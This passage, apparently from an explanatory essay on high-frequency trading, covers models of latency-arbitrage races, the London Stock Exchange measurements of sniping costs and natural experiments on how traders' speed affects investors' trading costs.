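For this reason, a pact to stop spending on speed is very different from a rule that removes the prize. If the ten firms agreed to stay slow, they would keep the 90p an hour they now spend on equipment, and investors would pay exactly what they paid before. The pact would also have to bind newcomers, because the cost of speed is the only thing in the model that limits the number of firms. Without that cost, more firms would enter to share the 90p. If a rule made being first irrelevant, as Budish and colleagues intend with their frequent batch auctions, firms would have no reason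 to race. The half-spread would fall to zero, because the model contains no other reason for one, and investors would keep the 90p.

A tax on speed would work more like the pact, except that the government would get the money. Suppose each firm pays 9p in tax on top of 9p for equipment. The prize then supports five firms instead of ten. Spending on equipment falls from 90p to 45p, the tax raises 45p, and investors still pay a half-spread of 1p.

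In Sourbut and colleagues' example of the two self-driving cars, the passengers themselves suffered the congestion. The cost of the trading race instead falls on investors, who are not players in the game, and an agreement among the players would not help them.

### How much of the prize goes to waste

The spread condition holds whenever there are two or more equally fast firms. The entry condition, which equates the prize with spending on speed, is less secure because it also requires free entry and equal costs.

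Suppose that only four firms can compete, perhaps because good tower sites or engineers who can design the chips are scarce. They spend 9p each, or 36p in total, and keep 54p as profit, while investors still pay 90p. Something like this may have happened on the Chicago route after most of the microwave builders dropped out, although other traders could rent capacity.

Unequal costs have a similar effect. Suppose the most efficient firm pays 1p an hour for speed, the next 2p, the next 3p and so on. Nine firms will enter, since each wins a ninth of the 90p prize, or 10p, and the ninth firm's costs are 9p. A tenth firm would pay 10p to win 9p. Together the nine spend 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45p. Half of the prize pays for speed, and the other half is profit for firms that are good at building fast systems. Only the last firm to enter comes close to breaking even. The more efficient firms would lose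 money if a rule removed the prize, so they have a reason to oppose it that they wouldn't have if every firm broke even.

Some of the spending is a transfer. When a firm builds a chain of towers, it uses up steel and engineers' time that could have gone to other purposes. When it pays an exchange for co-location or a fast data feed, much of the fee may move from the firm's shareholders to the exchange's. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, point out that all 13 American share exchanges in early 2019 used the continuous order book that leads to sniping, and exchanges earn money by selling privileged access to fast traders. If 3p of each firm's 9p were pure profit for the exchange, the race would use up 60p of real resources an hour and transfer 30p to the exchange's owners.

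The prize measures what investors pay, but it usually overstates how much the race wastes. It can also understate the waste, because real firms, unlike those in the model, misjudge their chances, and optimistic firms can together spend more than the prize is worth. The abandoned microwave links on the Chicago route are a likely example.

The model also leaves out the cost of trades that never happen. Its investors trade whatever the spread, so the 90p they lose is a payment that deters nobody. Real investors may decide that a trade is not worth the cost. If ten of the 90 stayed away, the half-spread for the other 80 would rise to 1.11p, and the ten would miss out on whatever they had hoped to gain by trading. Measures of sniping profits would not include those missed gains.

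### Whether earlier prices are worth anything

Nobody in the model uses the share price to decide anything. The investors trade for reasons of their own, and the firms read the true value from the public signal. Whether the price catches up with the signal a millisecond or a minute later therefore matters only through its effect on who wins the race. The conclusion that the race is pure waste depends partly on this assumption that nobody uses the price.

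Budish replies that a few milliseconds are too short to matter to anyone outside the race. A company reports its earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, after the market has closed. In the worked example, ten firms spend 90p an hour on ten price jumps, or 9p per jump. For the race to pay for itself, society would have to gain 9p each time a price moved by 10p a few milliseconds sooner. A factory owner or a pension fund probably couldn't do anything useful with the information in that time.

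Some theorists do find a disadvantage in slower price updates. Aldridge cites a model by Du and Zhu (2017) in which traders bid in a series of auctions. When news arrives at unpredictable times, the auctions should be held far more often than news arrives, because infrequent auctions leave traders unable to respond. This is a good argument against making a market wait for minutes, but it is less clear that it supports a race measured in microseconds. In the worked example, news arrives every six minutes on average, so a market that traded once a second would already trade 360 times for each piece of news.

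### When firms dislike risk

Firms in Budish and colleagues' model do not mind losing money in one race if they make it back in another. In *Need for Speed?*, Menkveld and Zoican (2017) instead assume that a loss weighs more heavily on a firm than a gain of the same size. They also let the exchange take some time to process each message. As in the 2015 model, one fast firm posts quotes and the rest, the snipers, try to pick them off, with equal chances of being first. Menkveld and Zoican call the snipers "bandits".

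The result that the number of firms, N, does not matter fails if losses count for more than gains, because N then stays in Menkveld and Zoican's formula for the spread. If gains and losses count equally, N cancels out of this formula too, and the formula turns into the one by Budish and colleagues as the exchange's delay shrinks to zero. The provider takes a loss (N − 1)/N of the time and misses a chance to snipe 1/N of the time, so each extra sniper shifts the balance towards losses.

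In the example, suppose that firms dislike losing a penny as much as they like gaining two, and ignore the exchange's delay. The half-spread is then 1.74p with ten firms and 1.78p with 20. Investors therefore pay slightly more when more firms join the race, but most of the increase from the original 1p comes from the firms' dislike of risk. With ten firms, investors pay about 157p an hour, while the prize, which is the profit available from sniping, is only about 83p. The difference compensates the provider for the risk.

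Menkveld and Zoican mainly ask what happens when an exchange speeds up its own systems. They find two opposing effects on the spread. While messages travel through a slow exchange, an ordinary investor sometimes reaches the quote before the duel between the provider and the bandits is settled. A faster exchange leaves less time for this, so the provider trades with bandits more often and with investors less often, and has to widen the spread. But a faster exchange also lets the provider update its quotes sooner after news, which reduces its risk and allows a narrower spread.

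On balance, a faster exchange widens the spread when news arrives rarely relative to investors, and narrows it when news arrives often. The threshold depends on the number of fast firms and how much they dislike risk. In the cases that Menkveld and Zoican plot, cutting the exchange's delay by three quarters changes the half-spread by only one or two per cent, although they chose those cases as illustrations, not to match a real market.

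The benefit comes entirely from the lower risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Menkveld and Zoican (2014) assumed that firms were neutral towards risk and found that a faster exchange only made investors worse off. In that version, monitoring the news also costs money, and once the exchange is fast enough, providers start paying for it to protect themselves from bandits. As in the 2015 model, this spending is worthwhile for each provider but doesn't benefit the public.

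### Models in which speed helps other traders

In the 2015 model, speed decides who wins a race and has no other use. Several economists have asked what happens if speed also helps people trade.

*Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) starts from the fact that one share trades on many exchanges. A fast connection helps an institution find the best quote before it disappears, so more worthwhile trades take place. It also lets the institution see market information before slower traders do, so the slower traders lose money to it. An institution deciding whether to buy a fast connection counts its own gains and ignores these losses. Too many institutions therefore buy one, although some investment in speed is good.

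Their policy advice differs accordingly. A complete ban on fast trading would eliminate the better search along with the harm, and Biais and colleagues find that it is worse than letting two kinds of market coexist, one open to fast traders and one closed to them. The best policy in their model is a single market for everyone, with a tax on fast technology that charges each buyer for the harm it does to others. In the 2015 model, a tax reduces the waste but doesn't change the spread. The results differ because the victims in Biais and colleagues' model are slow, so fewer fast traders means less harm. A provider in the 2015 model is exactly as fast as the firms that snipe it, so it needs the same spread whether it faces one rival or a hundred.

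The most direct challenge is *Trading Speed Competition*, in which Bongaerts, Kong and Van Achter argue that firms may buy too little speed. They divide traders into makers, who post quotes, and takers, who accept them, and let both sides pay to monitor the market more quickly. A trade happens only if a maker has posted a quote and a taker notices it in time. When makers become faster, takers find more quotes to accept, so speed becomes more useful to takers. Faster takers likewise make speed more useful to makers. Because neither side is rewarded for the benefit its speed brings to the other, both may spend less than would be best for everyone.

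The incentive for an arms race remains, because a faster maker takes business from slower makers and a faster taker does the same to other takers. Whether firms spend too much or too little on speed depends on whether this incentive is stronger than the mutual benefit, which depends on how much each additional trade is worth. If a trade is equally valuable however soon it follows the last one, the mutual benefit is usually stronger and firms underinvest. If trades become less valuable as they come closer together, an arms race is much more likely.

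Bongaerts and colleagues think the case of declining value is more realistic, and they support it with a model of an investor who gets chances to adjust a portfolio at random times. Suppose someone wants to keep half of their savings in shares and half in bonds. After a month of price changes, the proportions may have drifted far enough to be worth correcting. A second after that correction, they have hardly moved, so another trade achieves almost nothing. The paper therefore allows for underinvestment in theory but gives a reason to doubt it at high speeds.

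The model also leaves out trades like sniping, because no firm in it both posts quotes and accepts them, whereas firms in a sniping race do both. Bongaerts and colleagues reply that value comes from trade between those who mostly post quotes (makers) and those who mostly accept them. They note that trades among makers are very common but only move money around within that group. Sniping is one of these trades, so a model without them can't be used to learn much about how costly sniping is. Bongaerts and colleagues also mention that technology developed for trading could prove useful elsewhere, as the internet did, but they found no reliable way to measure this.

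In an older paper, *High-Frequency Trading and Market Stability*, two of the same economists, Bongaerts and Van Achter (2015), consider speed and information processing separately. They find that traders who have only speed technology adopt it only when this benefits society as a whole, and that traders who have only better information processing cause mild inefficiencies. High-frequency traders combine the two. The reassuring result about speed alone does not apply to a sniper, because it has to recognise that a price change in Chicago has made a quote in New Jersey stale and then reach that quote first.

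The disagreement between these models and the 2015 one is largely about whether speed creates trades that would not otherwise happen. In the worked example, 90 investors trade in an hour however fast the firms are. That seems a fair description of a share that has a quote on the book throughout the day, because an arriving investor will find one whether the provider reacts in 10 microseconds or in 5. It fits much less well with a market in which people update prices by hand and a buyer may see a quote that is seconds out of date. Faster monitoring could plausibly have produced many extra trades while exchanges were replacing human specialists, but very few once firms were competing over the length of a cable.

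## Measurements: how much money the races capture

The 2015 model by Budish and colleagues predicts that faster technology will shorten the races without reducing the profit at stake. They compared this prediction with seven years of prices for the S&P 500 future in Chicago and a fund in New Jersey that tracks the same index. They looked for moments when a trader could have bought one and sold the other at a profit, and timed how long each opportunity lasted. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The median profit stayed near 0.08 index points, or $4 on a futures contract that pays $50 a point.

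Traders came to close price gaps about fourteen times sooner, but the gaps were just as wide when they reached them. Ordinary price competition would have narrowed the gaps, just as the profit on each sale falls when shops undercut one another.

Budish and colleagues estimate that the whole trade is worth about $75 million a year. That estimate covers a single pair of investments, which they could study because the link between the two prices is simple. Firms also race over options and the shares behind them, Treasury bonds with slightly different maturities, sets of three currencies and many other combinations. Nobody knows how to estimate the total profit on all these trades from the profit on one.

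### Price gaps between exchanges

Other researchers tried to cover more of the market by comparing prices for the same American share. Ding, Hanna and Hendershott (2014) compared the exchanges' own fast data feeds with the slower consolidated feed, which combines quotes from every exchange. Wah (2016) and Dewhurst and colleagues (2019) compared the prices on different exchanges. All of these researchers measured the number and size of the price gaps. But as Aquilina and colleagues point out, none of them could tell which gaps a trader could have exploited.

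The New York Stock Exchange's computers in Mahwah, New Jersey, are 56 kilometres from Nasdaq's in Carteret. Light needs at least 186 microseconds to cover that distance (Borrill 2026, *Engineered Simultaneity*). Suppose a share's price rises in Mahwah, then rises in Carteret 100 microseconds later because market-makers there have seen the same futures price. The data will show a price gap between the exchanges, but no message from Mahwah could have reached Carteret before the gap closed. Small errors in the recorded times also create some false gaps by making simultaneous price changes look staggered.

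Adding up every gap therefore gives an upper bound on what traders could have earned from this kind of race, but not from sniping as a whole. Comparing one share's prices across exchanges does not detect a fund quote that went stale because a future's price moved.

A few economists had data that identified individual trading firms. Baron and colleagues (2019), for example, found in Swedish data that faster high-frequency traders earned significantly more than slower ones. But they did not separate profits from sniping from profits from ordinary market-making.

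### Finding the losers

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill could count failed attempts to snipe or cancel because the British financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's message records. The records contain 2.2 billion messages and cover every share in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest British companies, over 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015.

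The exchange sends a rejection to anyone who tries to snipe or cancel too late, so each rejection records someone who lost a race.

Aquilina and colleagues count a group of messages as a race if it meets four conditions:

- At least two traders act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
- At least one of them tries to trade. The others may try either to trade or to cancel.
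- At least one succeeds and at least one fails.
- They all act at the same time.

The last condition needs a definition, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant if the clock is fine enough. The researchers counted two messages as simultaneous if the second trader could not have been responding to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest trader in the data needed another 29 microseconds to respond. So a message that arrived less than 179 microseconds after the first could not have been a response to it. Both traders were probably reacting to something else, such as a futures price. The researchers calculated this limit separately for each race. It averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500 because over longer periods the second trader might have seen fresh news from another market.

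Suppose an offer to sell at £20 has just gone stale. One sniper's order reaches the exchange first, another's arrives 7 microseconds later, and the owner's cancellation arrives after 60 microseconds. The first sniper gets the shares and the other two traders get rejections. The message data record a race with one winner and two losers, but the public data record only a purchase at £20, which looks just like a purchase by a pension fund that wanted the shares.

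Some messages will arrive close together by chance, but far too few to explain the results. For a typical share in the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies, messages that could belong to a race arrive slightly more than once a second. If they arrived independently, two would fall within 200 microseconds of each other, on the same side of the book, about 1.4 times a day. Even if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half-hour, and the window were 500 microseconds, there would be only about 13 such pairs. The researchers found 537 races a day. (They count each price separately, so a large jump that makes offers stale at two prices adds two races to the total.)

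### What a race is worth

The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, but the median was 46, and in a tenth of races the margin was about 200 or more. Races in the average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day but accounted for 22% of the day's trading by value. Shares in the next 250 companies averaged 70 races a day each, and races accounted for an average of 17% of their trading. A quarter of these companies had hardly any races.

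To value a race, Aquilina and colleagues compared the price in the race with the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer ten seconds later. The average FTSE 100 race was worth about half a tick (the smallest amount by which a price can change on the exchange), or slightly less than £2. Most of the money came from a minority of races. The median race was worth nothing, while one in ten was worth about £8 or more and one in a hundred was worth at least £45.

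The choice of ten seconds affects the result. A sniper who buys at the offer has paid more than the midpoint, so it starts with a small loss on paper and gains as other quotes adjust to the news. The average profit on a FTSE 100 race was 40p when measured after a millisecond, £1.72 after a second and £1.95 after ten seconds, then levelled off.

Across all 350 companies, 22% of races showed a loss after one second and 29% after ten. Losses occur because real signals are right only on average, whereas in the 2015 model the public signal gives a share's exact value and a winner never loses money. Sniping is still much safer than most fast trading. Excluding races that broke even, about 70% made money within the first second, while the head of the trading firm Virtu has said that 51% or 52% of its trades are profitable.

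In roughly one race in eight, someone had posted a more attractive quote less than 100 microseconds earlier. This fits a theory by Li, Wang and Ye, in which large investors' algorithms sometimes post quotes that are generous from the start, and fast firms race to profit by accepting them. In most races, however, the share's quotes had been steady, which suggests the trigger was news from elsewhere.

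### The cost of a £1 million trade

The races on the London exchange were worth about £132,000 a day in total, with daily totals ranging from £82,000 to £272,000. Dividing race profits by the value of all trading gives a cost of 0.42 basis points, or £42 on a £1 million trade. But about a fifth of that trading took place in the races, and the cost falls on everyone else. Spread over the remaining trades, it comes to 0.53 basis points, or £53 per £1 million. A household that buys £5,000 of shares pays about 27p.

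The average half-spread was about 3.2 basis points, so an investor paid roughly £320 to trade £1 million of shares at once. Sniping accounts for only part of the £320, because real liquidity providers must also recover what they lose to traders with private information. Aquilina and colleagues extend the spread condition to include both kinds of loss, and use it to work out how much the spread would shrink without sniping:

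saving = race profits ÷ half-spreads paid outside races

The figure of about 17% is 0.53 basis points divided by 3.2. It describes a market without sniping, which nobody has observed in London, and the calculation assumes that competition would make providers pass the whole saving on to investors. Budish, one of the three researchers, had proposed frequent batch auctions as the way to eliminate sniping, which is a reason for other economists to repeat the work.

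The same paper attributes about a third of the spread to races. This figure is larger than the 17% because it measures how far a share's midpoint moves once a sniper has traded, while the 17% includes only the sniper's profit. For the largest companies, the midpoint moved about 5 basis points. The sniper pays the half-spread of about 3 basis points to get the shares and keeps the remaining 2 as profit.

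Liquidity providers lost about £180 on every £1 million they traded in races and earned about £23 on every £1 million they traded outside them. The fastest firms lost nearly as much per pound traded as the slower ones when someone traded against their outdated quotes.

### Who wins, and from whom

Three firms won more than half of the FTSE 100 races, and six won 82%. One of those six was the first loser in 85% of races. The most successful firm won 21% and was the first loser in another 18%. This is what the model would predict for a small group of almost equally fast firms that take turns winning, with everyone else too slow to compete. An American trading executive told one of the researchers that, at about the same time, seven firms were in the "lead lap" of the race in the United States.

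The six firms did not all trade in the same way. Four of them mostly sniped, while the other two also posted many quotes.

| Share of FTSE 100 race activity | Races won | Value taken from quotes | Successful cancellations | Value supplied by quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms that mostly snipe | 54% | 57% | 21% | 11% |
| Two firms that do both | 28% | 22% | 61% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 18% | 21% | 18% | 58% |

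Snipers won about 90% of all races in London. Unlike in the simplest version of the model, most of the quotes they hit belonged to slower traders. Traders outside the top six tried to cancel in fewer than 8% of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that a slow trader is notified that its quote has been taken before it realises the quote is stale.

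Slow providers can still afford to post quotes they can't cancel in time. In the earlier example, a provider that loses every race breaks even at a half-spread of 1p if it spends nothing on speed. Aquilina and colleagues prove that slow and fast providers can coexist at the same spread.

### How much depends on the definition of a race

These results depend heavily on how close together messages must be to count as simultaneous. The researchers repeated their calculations with time windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds and with stricter requirements on how many traders took part.

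| Definition of a race | Races per day in a FTSE 100 share | Share of all trading | Cost per £1 million traded | Possible cut in the cost of liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two traders within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | £20 | 7% |
| Three traders, standard window | 229 | 12% | £29 | 10% |
| Two traders, standard window | 537 | 21% | £42 | 17% |
| Two traders within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | £60 | 28% |
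| Two traders within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | £74 | 42% |

The highest cost estimate is almost four times the lowest. This uncertainty is much larger than the statistical error, and more data of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

The standard window may be too narrow. Two firms may respond to the same futures price from Chicago over different networks, one by microwave and the other by fibre, and arrive more than a millisecond apart. The standard window leaves out this race. All the definitions also miss traders who see from the order book that they are too late and so send no message. On the other hand, news can arrive during a 3-millisecond window, so some of the additional races it counts may be separate responses to different events. The 500-microsecond row seems to deserve as much weight as the standard one. Weighting them equally would put the cost closer to £60 than £40.

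Total race profits fall by only about a third if a race must include at least three traders instead of two. The stricter definition excludes more than half of the races, but the remaining races are worth about 60% more on average.

### From one exchange to $5 billion

The most-quoted figure from the London study is its worldwide estimate of race profits. These profits rose and fell with trading volume, which alone explained 81% of their day-to-day variation. Aquilina and colleagues therefore treated the cost of 0.42 basis points as a fixed rate and applied it to other markets. This gives about £60 million a year for Britain and $4.8 billion for the world's share markets in 2018, which implies about $114 trillion of trading worldwide. Allowing for that year's calmer prices lowers the worldwide estimate to $4.7 billion.

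The narrowest definition of a race gives a total of $2.3 billion for the same year, and the widest gives $8.4 billion. In 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile and trading heavy, the main estimates were $6.5 billion and $7 billion.

American exchanges account for about $2.7 billion of the 2018 total, more than half, but the researchers had no message data from them. American shares trade on many more venues than British ones, so a price change probably leaves more stale quotes, which would make the estimate too low. The researchers did not adjust for differences between countries in the number of exchanges, their distance from one another or the role of index funds. The total also includes about $590 million for Shanghai and Shenzhen, on the assumption that trading there resembles trading in London.

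The volume figures for some exchanges include opening and closing auctions, which the calculation would ideally leave out. The figures also omit all trading away from the exchanges. As a cross-check, the researchers applied their 17% saving to an average of spreads around the world and got about $6 billion. This does not test the London result, because it uses the same 17%.

The data also cover only nine weeks in 2015. Trading systems have become far faster since then, but the futures and fund prices suggest that speed does not change how much money is available in the races. If so, the age of the data matters less than changes in volatility and trading volume. Nine weeks is too short a period to test this in London.

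The estimate covers only shares and exchange-traded funds. It leaves out futures, government bonds, currencies and options, which all trade on electronic order books and have closely linked prices. A total for all markets would probably be larger, but there is no comparable estimate for the others.

### The prize and what firms spend

The $5 billion is an estimate of the prize and doesn't measure what firms spent on towers, chips or engineers. Spending would equal the prize only with free entry, and the dominance of six firms in London suggests that entry may be restricted.

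FTSE 100 races in London were worth about £106,000 a day. The most successful firm won 21% of them, so if those races were of average value, it earned roughly £22,000 a day, or £5.6 million a year, before costs. The same equipment would also have helped it on other exchanges. Without the firm's accounts, we can't tell how much of that income it spent on staying fast.

### Whether the sums are small

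In 2016 Bill Harts, who headed a lobbying group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Some measurements suggest the sums are small. Borrill recounts that Bartlett and McCrary compared the official best quotes for American shares with the more current quotes a trader could calculate from the exchanges' own feeds. The two matched 97% of the time. The total gain available from the differences was $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading, or about $4 per $1 million.

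That is less than a tenth of the London estimate, but the two studies measured different things. Bartlett and McCrary counted gains from a delay in the official feed. The London races took place on one exchange, which has no such feed, and the first message to arrive won. Borrill accepts that the gains from the feed are small and treats the $5 billion as the cost of deciding trades by order of arrival.

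Aquilina and colleagues agree with the industry that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about sniping, since it costs them only a few pence on an occasional purchase. They argue that sniping matters because 17% of the cost of liquidity is a lot of money for large investors, and because of the total amount that fast firms can win.

Both descriptions are accurate. A cost of half a basis point gives the average investor almost no reason to campaign for a change, but because the total prize is worth billions, a few firms have a strong reason to buy faster equipment and, as Aquilina and colleagues note, to defend the present system. The cost per trade is therefore a poor predictor of how hard firms will race.

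### Dark pools

Researchers with regulatory data have also studied sniping in dark pools, which are private trading venues that do not display orders. Many dark pools take their prices from a public exchange. If the public price moves and the dark pool is slow to update, a fast trader can buy or sell there at the old price. A customer waiting in the pool has no quote to correct, because the venue sets the price.

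A 2016 paper by Aquilina and three other researchers for the British regulator estimated the potential profit from this at about £4.2 million a year in Britain. *Diving into the depths of dark pool pricing*, the law firm Allen & Overy's account of the paper, reports its conclusion that the net amount was relatively small, and also reports that high-frequency traders generally gained at other participants' expense. According to Borrill, they were on the profitable side of these trades 96% to 99% of the time.

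*Sharks in the dark* (Aquilina, Foley and colleagues, 2023), by the same four researchers, found a substantial amount of trading at stale prices in dark pools and large costs for the customers whose orders were waiting. High-frequency traders almost never left orders waiting there. The earlier estimate is still modest beside the £60 million a year from races on British exchanges, but in both places the fastest firms mostly take money from slower traders with standing orders.

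### Evidence from Chicago and Nasdaq in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence from a futures market comes from Maciejewski, who used the Chicago exchange's public feed for its Nasdaq-100 future. Over 40 trading sessions, he measured 512 million gaps between consecutive events in the matching engine (new quotes, changes, cancellations and trades). About one event in six came less than 7.5 microseconds after the one before. The shortest 1% of gaps were at most 0.18 microseconds, which means the next order was already waiting when the engine finished the previous one.

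One would expect such tight bunching if many firms responded to the same news, but it could have other causes. Maciejewski therefore looked at what kinds of event occurred close together. Most were ordinary quotes and cancellations, in almost the same proportions as events further apart. Only 2% of the gaps shorter than 16 microseconds followed a trade.

When the next event after a trade came within 16 microseconds, it was another trade 11.7% of the time and a cancellation 37.4% of the time. When it came between 0.1 and 1 millisecond later, those shares were 2.2% and 23.5%. A race would produce such a burst of trades and cancellations, as snipers take some quotes and the owners of other quotes withdraw them.

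*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) gives similar evidence from Nasdaq shares. About a quarter of the events in its data came too soon after the previous update to be responses to it. Some were probably part of races, while others were unrelated orders that happened to arrive together.

These findings suggest that firms were still racing ten years after the London data, and in a futures market that the $5 billion estimate excludes. Without data on failed orders, however, Maciejewski could not calculate what share of trading took place in races or how much profit the races produced.

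Repeating the London study elsewhere would require the rejected messages. Aquilina and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, most regulators did not collect these messages and exchanges did not keep them consistently. The team offered its code to other researchers and regulators, and most wanted to see studies of American shares, futures, government bonds and currencies. In September 2026, Aldridge still relied on the London data for direct evidence of how common the races are and what they cost.

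## Natural experiments: what investors gain or lose when traders get faster

The London records show how much money fast firms won in races, but not whether the same speed helped investors the rest of the time. Fast firms concentrate on large companies, whose shares are cheap to trade anyway, so comparing shares that attract many fast traders with shares that attract few doesn't answer this. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the state of the market changed traders' speed, such as a storm or an exchange's timetable for installing software.

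Most of these studies split the cost of a trade into two parts. Suppose the midpoint between the best bid and offer is 100p, an investor buys at 101p, and a few seconds later the midpoint is 100.6p. The investor has paid an effective half-spread of 1p. Of that, 0.6p is the price impact, the amount the price has moved against the liquidity provider, and the provider keeps the other 0.4p. Price impact is high when providers often trade with people who know more or react sooner, so sniping raises it.

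### When snipers lose or gain a lead

Heavy rain and snow interrupt microwave signals, and traders' systems then switch automatically to fibre. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, used these interruptions to study 2011 and 2012, when only a small group of firms had microwave links from Chicago to the New York area. A storm on the route took away those firms' lead until the weather cleared. Share prices in New Jersey then responded to futures prices two milliseconds later than usual, exactly the difference between microwave and fibre at the time. While the fastest firms were slowed, price impact fell by up to 6.7% and investors' trading costs by up to 5.2%.

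An earlier version of the paper, Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), compares trading in each of the 100 most active exchange-traded funds during wet periods with trading in the same fund during dry ones, allowing for market volatility. It adds up the rain and snow at 83 weather stations along the route for every 15-minute interval. The heaviest spells made up about a tenth of the time and lasted 49 minutes on average. Fewer trades took place during them, as one would expect if some sniping had stopped.

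Bad weather might also affect traders' moods, so Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the test using only rain in Ohio, which all the networks cross but where few financial firms work, and the results held. Rain also had no effect on trading costs in the Chicago futures market. This fits the explanation too, because futures prices usually move first, so firms had little reason to use scarce microwave capacity to send news to Chicago.

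Around the end of 2012, one microwave company began selling the latest prices from its network to anyone who paid a small fee, and others soon copied it. The exclusive lead disappeared, and in 2013 and 2014 rain no longer affected trading costs. Shkilko and Sokolov also compared the autumn before this change with the following spring, and found that price impact, spreads and volatility fell and trading volume rose. This comparison is weaker than the one based on rain, because the change affected every fund at once and anything else that happened that winter could have contributed.

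In the 2015 model by Budish and colleagues, moving all the racers from microwave back to fibre would leave the spread unchanged. The fall in costs during storms is closer to what Biais and colleagues predict, because in their model the harm comes from differences in speed between traders. Many liquidity providers in New Jersey had no microwave link, so rain removed their fastest rivals' speed advantage.

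Harts, the high-frequency traders' lobbyist, took the study as support for the industry. In his summary, some measures of market quality declined when only a few firms had microwave, then recovered once access became widespread. This is a fair point against exclusive access, but a poor defence of the spending on microwave. If quality only returned to its earlier level, investors ended up roughly where they had been with fibre, after firms had paid for the new networks.

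An experiment from China shows the reverse case, in which fast traders gain an advantage. The Shenzhen exchange sends out detailed order data through ten channels and assigns each share to one of them for the day. When trading opens at 9.30, so many orders come in that the channels become congested, and the data can arrive more than ten seconds late. The delay makes little difference to household investors, whose trading apps show a summary that updates every few seconds, but fast traders depend on the detailed data.

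In *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the fact that delays clear sooner in some channels than in others. On 20 October 2025, for example, the delay took 38 seconds after the opening to fall below three seconds in the faster channels and 47 seconds in the slower ones. For the nine seconds in between, traders had fairly fresh data for some shares but not for others. Guo and colleagues compared the two groups of shares during such gaps on 24 trading days.

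In the shares with fresher data, more orders to buy or sell immediately matched the best available quote exactly, a sign that traders were acting on current prices. The range of prices within a second grew by 1 basis point, and spreads wider than the minimum became 3 percentage points more common. The average cost of trading did not change. Liquidity providers lost an extra 1.30 basis points to prices moving against them, measured over a purchase and a sale together, and their earnings fell by 1.35 basis points.

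So the providers bore the cost, not the investors. But the providers had only seconds to react, whereas a spell of heavy rain on the microwave route lasted most of an hour. If fast traders kept such an advantage all day, providers would probably widen their quotes to recover the loss. Guo and colleagues also found one small benefit, a fall of 0.04 basis points in temporary pricing errors.

The Shenzhen evidence comes from a few seconds near the opening, the most hectic part of the day. The delays are also far longer than the margins that decide races in London. Guo and colleagues could not identify the traders, so they inferred fast trading from the prices of orders. Quoted spreads in the two groups were already moving differently before the faster channels cleared, so the finding that the average quoted spread didn't change deserves little weight.

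### When liquidity providers get faster

In September 2012 the Stockholm exchange offered co-located firms a faster connection for an extra fee, advertised as cutting the time between sending an order and receiving confirmation by more than 20%. *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2015) found that the buyers were mainly market-makers and that trading became cheaper, even for traders without co-location. The effective spread fell by 2.0%, from an average of 420 kronor to 412 on a trade of 500,000 kronor. The market could also absorb a trade 8% larger before the price moved.

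The market-makers used their speed partly to avoid being sniped, but Brogaard and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the lower risk of holding shares. A market-maker that has just bought a large number of shares will lose money if the price falls, so it usually lowers its bid to discourage more sellers. If it can react faster, a large holding is less risky and it can keep bidding competitively, as the fastest firms did after the upgrade. This benefit cannot arise in the 2015 model, because its firms can always exchange a share for its true value at no cost.

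The main weakness is that every share on the exchange got the new service at the same time. An earlier draft, Brogaard and colleagues (2013), compares 30 large shares in the four weeks before the upgrade with the same shares in October. Between the two periods, on 27 September, the exchange also began to let traders change the price of an existing order instead of cancelling it and sending another, which could have helped market-makers too. The data also leave out about 40% of trading in these shares, which took place on other venues.

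Other upgrades have had worse results. Menkveld and Zoican found that liquidity providers lost more to better-informed traders after the same group of exchanges installed a faster system in 2010. Gai, Yao and Ye studied two speed upgrades at Nasdaq that year and found that spreads did not change and the number of shares on offer fell.

The New York Stock Exchange's move to automatic quotes in 2003 provides a better comparison group. The exchange switched the first six stocks in January and the last in late May, so Hendershott and colleagues could compare stocks that had switched with stocks still waiting. Before the change, clerks typed in quotes all day and barely kept up. If an order changed the best price and the specialist did not update the quote, software usually did so after 30 seconds.

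For the largest fifth of companies, electronic messages increased by about 50% and the effective half-spread fell by 0.17 basis points, or about 5% of its average in the early 2000s. Price impact fell by more than the spread did, and liquidity providers kept the difference. Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition between algorithms to reduce providers' earnings. They suggest that good algorithms took time and money to build, so the first firms to have them faced few rivals.

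The study found no clear effect for the smallest companies. Most of these switched together on the last day, which left few shares to compare them with. Providers offered somewhat fewer shares at the best price, but the reduction was too small to outweigh the narrower spread, even for large orders.

### Why some investors gained and others did not

| Event | Change in speed | Who mainly used it | Investors' trading costs |
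|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic quotes in New York, 2003 | From updates by hand, sometimes 30 seconds late, to automatic ones | Algorithms that post quotes | Down about 5% for the largest companies |
| Co-location upgrade in Stockholm, 2012 | A fraction of a delay already measured in microseconds | Market-makers | Down 2.0% |
| Microwave links for a few firms, 2011–12 | 2 milliseconds | Mostly snipers | Up to 5.2% lower when rain removed the lead |
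| Fresher order data in Shenzhen, 2025 | Seconds | Traders who accept quotes | No clear change, but providers earned less |

In these four cases, investors gained when the extra speed went mainly to firms posting quotes, but not when it went mainly to firms accepting them. The amount of time saved explains less. The Stockholm upgrade saved the least time and still helped investors, while Shenzhen traders got data several seconds fresher and investors gained almost nothing. Four events in different markets cannot prove a general rule, and the New York case differs from the others because machines were replacing people.

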